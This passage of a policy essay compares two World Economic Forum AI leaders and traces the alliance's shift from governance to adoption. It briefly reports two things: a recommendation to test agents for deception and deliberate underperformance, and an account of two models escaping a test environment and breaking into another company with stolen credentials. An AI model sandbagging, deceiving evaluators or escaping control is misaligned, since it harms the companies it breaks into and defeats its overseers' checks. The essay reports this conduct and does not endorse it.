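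The report describes the limits of human supervision, which many AI policies rely on. An agent may act faster than anyone can check, and even experts may not be able to follow its reasoning. Reviewers get tired and tend to approve whatever the machine suggests. The report recommends saving human review for consequential events, rotating the reviewers and testing them with cases where the right answer is already known. It also recommends checking whether agents behave deceptively or underperform on purpose during tests. Because many agents may run on the same model, one flaw could affect all of them at once.

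This is good advice, but there is no evidence yet that it works. The report describes the profile as "an early contribution" and does not name any organisation that has used one. Like the earlier toolkits, it is voluntary.

### Sovereignty and the pace of adoption

By 2026 many governments wanted AI sovereignty, meaning control over the AI systems their countries depend on. Li thinks owning everything is impractical for most of them. At Davos that January she said the Forum was trying to move away from "full national AI ownership" and towards "strategic interdependence", Davies reports in *AI sovereignty requires partnerships, not isolation, says World Economic Forum's AI chief*. Each country would invest in what it does well and find partners for the rest. She praised Europe's cross-border partnerships as a model, but said many European start-ups still find it easier to expand into the United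 States than into neighbouring countries.

The World Economic Forum and the consulting firm Bain & Company set out the reasoning in *Rethinking AI Sovereignty* (2026). Investors put more than $600 billion into AI infrastructure, such as data centres, between 2010 and 2024. The United States and China account for about 65% of all investment in AI, from electricity to finished applications. Four companies earn about 90% of the revenue from making chips for other companies. Even a rich country can't quickly overcome this concentration by spending more. In Britain, for example, a new connection to the electricity grid takes about eight to ten years.

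The report therefore recommends that most countries specialise. Singapore keeps critical government and research work on infrastructure it controls and uses global cloud companies for much of the rest. India has only around 3% of the world's data centre capacity, but it invested early in rural broadband, digital skills and shared public data, and now uses AI widely in finance, health and farming. The report forecasts that annual investment in applications will reach about $1.5 trillion by 2030, far more than in infrastructure, so a country that was late to build data centres could still do well. A country can also store data abroad under its own law in a "digital embassy", as Estonia does in Luxembourg. In May 2026, the World Economic Forum published a follow-up paper with a framework for digital embassies.

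The economic case is convincing, and the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* reached a similar conclusion, recommending "deliberate interdependence" in January 2026, the same month as the Forum's report on sovereignty. The political case is more doubtful. Interdependence means that each side needs the other, but a country that rents its chips and models from American companies may have little to withhold if Washington cuts it off. The Forum's report recommends systems that work with several suppliers, which protects a country against one company raising its prices but does not help much if all the suppliers answer to the same government. Amazon Web Services and CoreWeave, which rent out computing power, contributed to the report and could lose customers if more countries built their own.

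Li told Davies that a year now is like "100 years in AI", but in a May interview, CGTN's *WEF* (2026), she said that deployment would take several years. Both can be true, because a company can get a new model in a day and then need years to reorganise its work around it. The World Economic Forum's *From Potential to Performance* (2026), a report on the first two MINDS rounds, found a growing divide between companies that could use AI at scale and those still struggling.

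Slow deployment slightly weakens her argument about speed. If hospitals and banks need years to adopt AI, governments have some time to write rules for its use there. Governments have much less time to deal with dangers from the models themselves, such as their use in cyberattacks.

### Industry's voice in the alliance

The obvious objection to AIGA is that it gives industry the most influence. Its member companies pay the Forum to belong, and some of them sell the AI that the alliance writes about. The consulting firms that help write the reports, including Accenture, Capgemini and Bain, earn money when clients adopt AI. All these companies gain from wide adoption and flexible rules, both of which Li recommends, although this does not mean that the advice is wrong.

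Li answers that the alliance also invites governments, academics and civil society, and that people outside it can learn from its work. The Forum holds webinars for its "digital members", and she said it tried to "democratize the knowledge as much as possible". The Forum's reports are free to read, and anyone may republish them unchanged for non-commercial purposes.

The contributor list of the October 2024 paper supports her to a fair extent. Of the 106 working group members it names, about 47 worked for companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and about 17 for governments or parliaments. Most of the others came from universities, international bodies and non-profits, and they included critics of the industry such as the Center for Humane Technology and the AI researcher Gary Marcus. Firth-Butterfield is also on the list, as head of her consultancy. Civil society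 has also had some part in the work on agents. Women in AI's *AI Agents in Action* (2025) describes the November report and credits the group's head of partnerships, Nebahat Arslan, as a contributor.

A place in the working group does not give a member control of the text, however. Most of the lead authors were Accenture staff, and the paper does not include the 700 comments or indicate which ones led to changes. The group behind the agent reports exists to bring together "chief science officers and AI producers", so industry dominates it by design. Webinars and free reports don't answer the objection, because they reach people only after the alliance has decided what to recommend.

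The paper gives good advice on this problem. It warns that civil society groups often join too late and have too little influence on decisions, and it tells governments to include them from the beginning, balance the sectors and be open about how they handle feedback. The alliance could start following its own advice by publishing the comments on its next report.

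## Where the two differ, and what explains the change

Firth-Butterfield and Li both gave interviews in January 2026, so it is possible to compare their views from the same time. Firth-Butterfield can be blunter because she has been independent since 2023, whereas Li represents an organisation that employers and AI companies pay to belong to. Firth-Butterfield told The Innovator that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok was a recent example of what can go wrong, after news reports that it was flooding X with sexualised photos of women and minors. Li criticised business leaders in her interview with Davies, but the article doesn't name any of them.

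### Jobs, energy and AI agents

Li criticised leaders who planned to cut entry-level jobs because of AI, calling this "the biggest mistake you will make". She thought young workers were "AI-native" and that companies should pair them with senior managers instead. Firth-Butterfield was talking about people who already had jobs. The chief executives she advises are keen on AI and can't understand why their employees don't use it. She tells them that employees "don't trust you not to sack them, and they don't trust AI".

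These two remarks fit together, since people who see junior posts disappear have good reason to worry about their own. But Firth-Butterfield's remedy is training, which deals only with distrust of AI and won't reassure anyone whose employer is planning redundancies. It is also hard to persuade employers to follow Li's advice, because a company that stops hiring juniors saves money at once and runs short of experienced staff only years later. In these interviews, both women appeal to employers' self-interest, and neither mentions any binding protection for workers.

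Li seems more worried about jobs than Mirek Dušek, a managing director of the Forum, who said in People's Daily Online's *WEF's Mirek Dušek* (2026) that the public debate focused too much on which jobs might disappear.

Li thought data centres' huge demand for electricity gave countries a chance to upgrade "outdated" energy systems and switch to clean power, and that this would benefit everyone. But energy systems won't get cleaner if countries meet the new demand by burning more gas.

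Firth-Butterfield was more concerned with who is responsible. She said that European companies with environmental commitments either ignored their use of AI or argued that its impact was the model provider's problem. She thought that everyone who uses AI shares the responsibility, including a teenager who asks a chatbot what to wear to school. She said each prompt uses about a quarter of a litre of water, plus energy. That is far more than AI developers have reported for an ordinary text question, so the teenager probably has little to feel guilty about. Her argument is much stronger for large companies, which can compare suppliers and ask them where their power comes from. She used to give governments similar advice about buying AI.

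The two are closest on AI agents. Firth-Butterfield worried that many companies let individual departments create their own, and said badly constrained agents could "create havoc really quickly". She wanted companies to have guidelines on what their agents were for and how to constrain them. AIGA had published its first report on governing agents two months before she said this. In May 2026 it added the playbook with a written permit for each agent, which is very close to what she asked for.

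Li's programme also aims to help companies use more agents. The playbook's subtitle is "Trusted Adoption, Authorization and Scaling". Firth-Butterfield doesn't oppose this aim, but her warning points to a practical difficulty with permits. They work only for agents the company knows about, and a department that builds its own may not tell anyone.

Neither is hostile to AI. "I'm not an AI pessimist," Firth-Butterfield told TIME in February 2024, and she opposed banning AI from toys or classrooms. She also worried that the almost three billion people without internet access would miss AI's benefits. Li similarly told Davies that AI should not widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

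### Whether to slow AI down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. The letter also called for new regulators, independent audits, and liability for harm caused by AI.

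Firth-Butterfield was still the Forum's head of AI, and the letter was the main story in her monthly news round-up, *AI leaders call for pause in systems training*. She reported who had signed it and what they wanted, then quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at some length on his company's approach to the risks. She did not say whether she agreed with either side. The Forum also published a video, *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*, in which Stuart Russell explained why he had signed.

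She may have signed the letter herself. *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a blog's copy of the signatures, includes "Kay Firth-Butterfield" at number 1,263, with no job or employer. The name is unusual, so it probably refers to her. However, people signed through an online form, and the Future of Life Institute has acknowledged that early versions of the list included false names. The blog's copy also lists several people twice. Without confirmation from her or the institute, the entry is not enough to establish that she signed.

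If she did, she kept her opinion out of her work for the Forum. She has been more open since she left. In her interviews, she came closest to supporting a slowdown in 2025, when she told the IAPP that the public should decide whether anyone builds superintelligent AI, though the public might decide to go ahead.

Starting with her June 2023 article with Jurgens, Li has responded to the speed of AI by calling for governments and companies to cooperate faster. She has not suggested in her main interviews that developers should wait for governments to catch up.

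The question returned in July 2026, when employees of AI companies signed a letter on pacing AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many of them did not want a pause. He said the companies wanted to be able to slow down at some point, with a third party's support. The letter came after two OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into another company's systems.

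Both leaders gave their interviews earlier in the year, before the July letter, so the interviews can't show what either thinks of it. But the escape is a hard case for both of them because it happened while the developer was testing its own models, when no customer's contract or permit would have applied.

### What happened to "governance"

The alliance's new name, the AI Global Alliance, keeps the old initials but drops "governance". The Forum still used the old name in its 2024–2025 annual report. It had switched by mid-2026, apparently in autumn 2025. The Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance* gives no date or reason for the change. Its timeline begins with the "Launch of the AI Global Alliance" in June 2023 and doesn't mention the old name.

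The alliance's stated aim has changed as well.

| Date | Name | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | AI Governance Alliance | Practical recommendations for the "responsible design, development and deployment" of generative AI |
| 2024–2025 | AI Governance Alliance | "Responsible and effective adoption" of AI, to transform industries, make countries more competitive, improve governance and encourage innovation |
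| Mid-2026 | AI Global Alliance | "Global adoption" of AI that is transparent, accountable and suited to society's needs |

The most important difference is that the 2023 aim included design and development, which are the job of the companies that build AI models, while the current aim is mostly about the people who use the models. The World Economic Forum's *Our Impact 2024-2025*, the source of the middle row, shows that the aim changed before the name did. The contrast with 2023 is not complete, though, because at the launch the Forum had already made applications one of the alliance's three priorities and wanted to "maximize the economic and social value" of generative AI.

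Governance is also still one of the three pillars of Li's centre, along with adoption and preparing countries for AI, according to the World Economic Forum's *Centre for AI Excellence*. The same page still describes the alliance much as its founders did, as a way to "address governance challenges" and "shape international norms". The Forum therefore describes the alliance in two different ways on its website, and neither description is strong evidence of what the alliance does.

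The alliance's reports are better evidence. Its timeline lists 13 individual reports and two series, up to June 2026. The table below counts each individual report once, by the main thing it helps readers do. Governance means setting rules and checks for AI, adoption means using it in an organisation or industry, and national competitiveness means making a country or region stronger in AI.

| Period | Governance | Adoption | National competitiveness |
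|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2025 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| January to June 2026 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The governance reports are the 2024 paper on generative AI, a playbook for responsible innovation and the two *AI Agents in Action* reports. The adoption reports include an introduction to agents, a framework for AI and energy, a report on the MINDS projects and two reports on reorganising companies around AI. The competitiveness reports cover regional cooperation, sovereignty, digital embassies and Asia.

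Some of these choices are debatable. The introduction to agents and the energy framework fit only loosely under adoption. The second *AI Agents in Action* report could count as adoption because of its title, although it is mostly about permissions. The two series fit the trend. Two of the three January 2024 briefing papers were about regulation and safety, while the January 2025 series was about using AI in particular industries.

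The alliance has kept publishing on governance at roughly the same rate, but its reports on other subjects have increased from one in 2024 to six in the first half of 2026.

By the same rule, Firth-Butterfield's best-known projects at the Forum all count as governance: the guidelines for government buyers and the toolkits for directors, executives and children. These are only a selection of her team's publications, so counting them would not give a fair comparison. The project for government buyers also tried to make officials less hesitant about AI, so the Forum was promoting adoption to some extent long before Li took over.

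### What caused the change

The Forum's reorganisation is the easiest explanation to test. Klaus Schwab stepped down as chair in April 2025. In August, Larry Fink of the investment firm BlackRock and André Hoffmann of the drug company Roche became interim co-chairs. Alois Zwinggi has since replaced Børge Brende as president and chief executive. Li's separate centre also dates from about the second half of 2025. If the reorganisation caused the change, the Forum's AI work should have been mainly about governance until the spring of 2025.

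The reports on industries and regional competitiveness came out in January 2025. In February the World Economic Forum (2025) announced plans with the technology conference VivaTech for a European Centre for AI Excellence in Paris, to promote AI adoption and make Europe more competitive. Despite its name, it was to be part of the affiliated network, not of Li's centre. The reorganisation may still explain what happened next. The alliance seems to have changed its name at about the time the new centre appeared, and a centre devoted to AI would be expected to publish more.

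The arrival of generative AI changed the Forum's work in early 2023, as it probably would have under any leader. The San Francisco summit on generative AI took place in late April, the month Firth-Butterfield left, according to TIME. Generative AI was also the alliance's stated subject when it started in June. But at first the technology made people more interested in governance. All four company executives who endorsed the alliance at its launch talked about governing AI, guardrails or frameworks.

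It could have led to the later interest in adoption, because companies had to try the new tools before they wanted advice on getting results from them. The title of the January 2026 report on MINDS, *Proof over Promise*, suggests something like this. But nobody can say in advance how long such a delay should be, so the theory would fit almost any date.

The evidence best fits the explanation that members and governments wanted the change, because it appeared in several parts of the Forum, and outside it, at about the same time. In 2024–2025 the alliance worked with all 22 of the Forum's industry groups. The stated purpose of the project on AI and cybersecurity was "secure adoption"; that project belongs to a different centre, although it also contributes to the alliance. The Forum linked the planned Paris centre to the summit that President Macron had held that month. Governments also changed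 their language. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute in June. By July 2026 Dušek was saying that companies had stopped asking who would deploy AI first and wanted to know how it could help them grow.

The Forum also has a motive to follow its members, since they pay for most of its work. Still, this evidence is circumstantial, because it shows that the Forum and its members moved in the same direction but not that the members asked for the change. There is also no clear sign that the new emphasis attracted more members. The annual report listed 644 members in the alliance, and the alliance's later web page lists just over 603.

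Li was probably not the main cause of the change, since it did not start soon after she took over and was not mostly in the work she runs. The alliance's first large report, in October 2024, was about governance, and she signed its foreword. The reports on industries and competitiveness began about 18 months after she became head of AI, and other parts of the Forum were changing in the same way.

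However, a new head may need that long to change a programme. Li was already stressing adoption in autumn 2024, a few months before those reports. She may have been leading the change or describing plans her colleagues had already agreed.

Firth-Butterfield's career also suggests that the head of AI had only a limited effect on the general direction of the Forum's AI work. Since leaving, she has helped companies and American hospitals use AI responsibly, and chief executives ask her why their staff won't use it. She would probably have heard the same question from the Forum's members if she had stayed.

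The leader's influence is easier to see in the choice of projects. The work on smart toys grew out of an interest that Firth-Butterfield already had in 2018. The alliance's timeline has no report on children or on government buying. Li's centre covers two subjects she worked on earlier, digital safety and the metaverse. It covers the metaverse through an initiative on combining AI with virtual and augmented reality.
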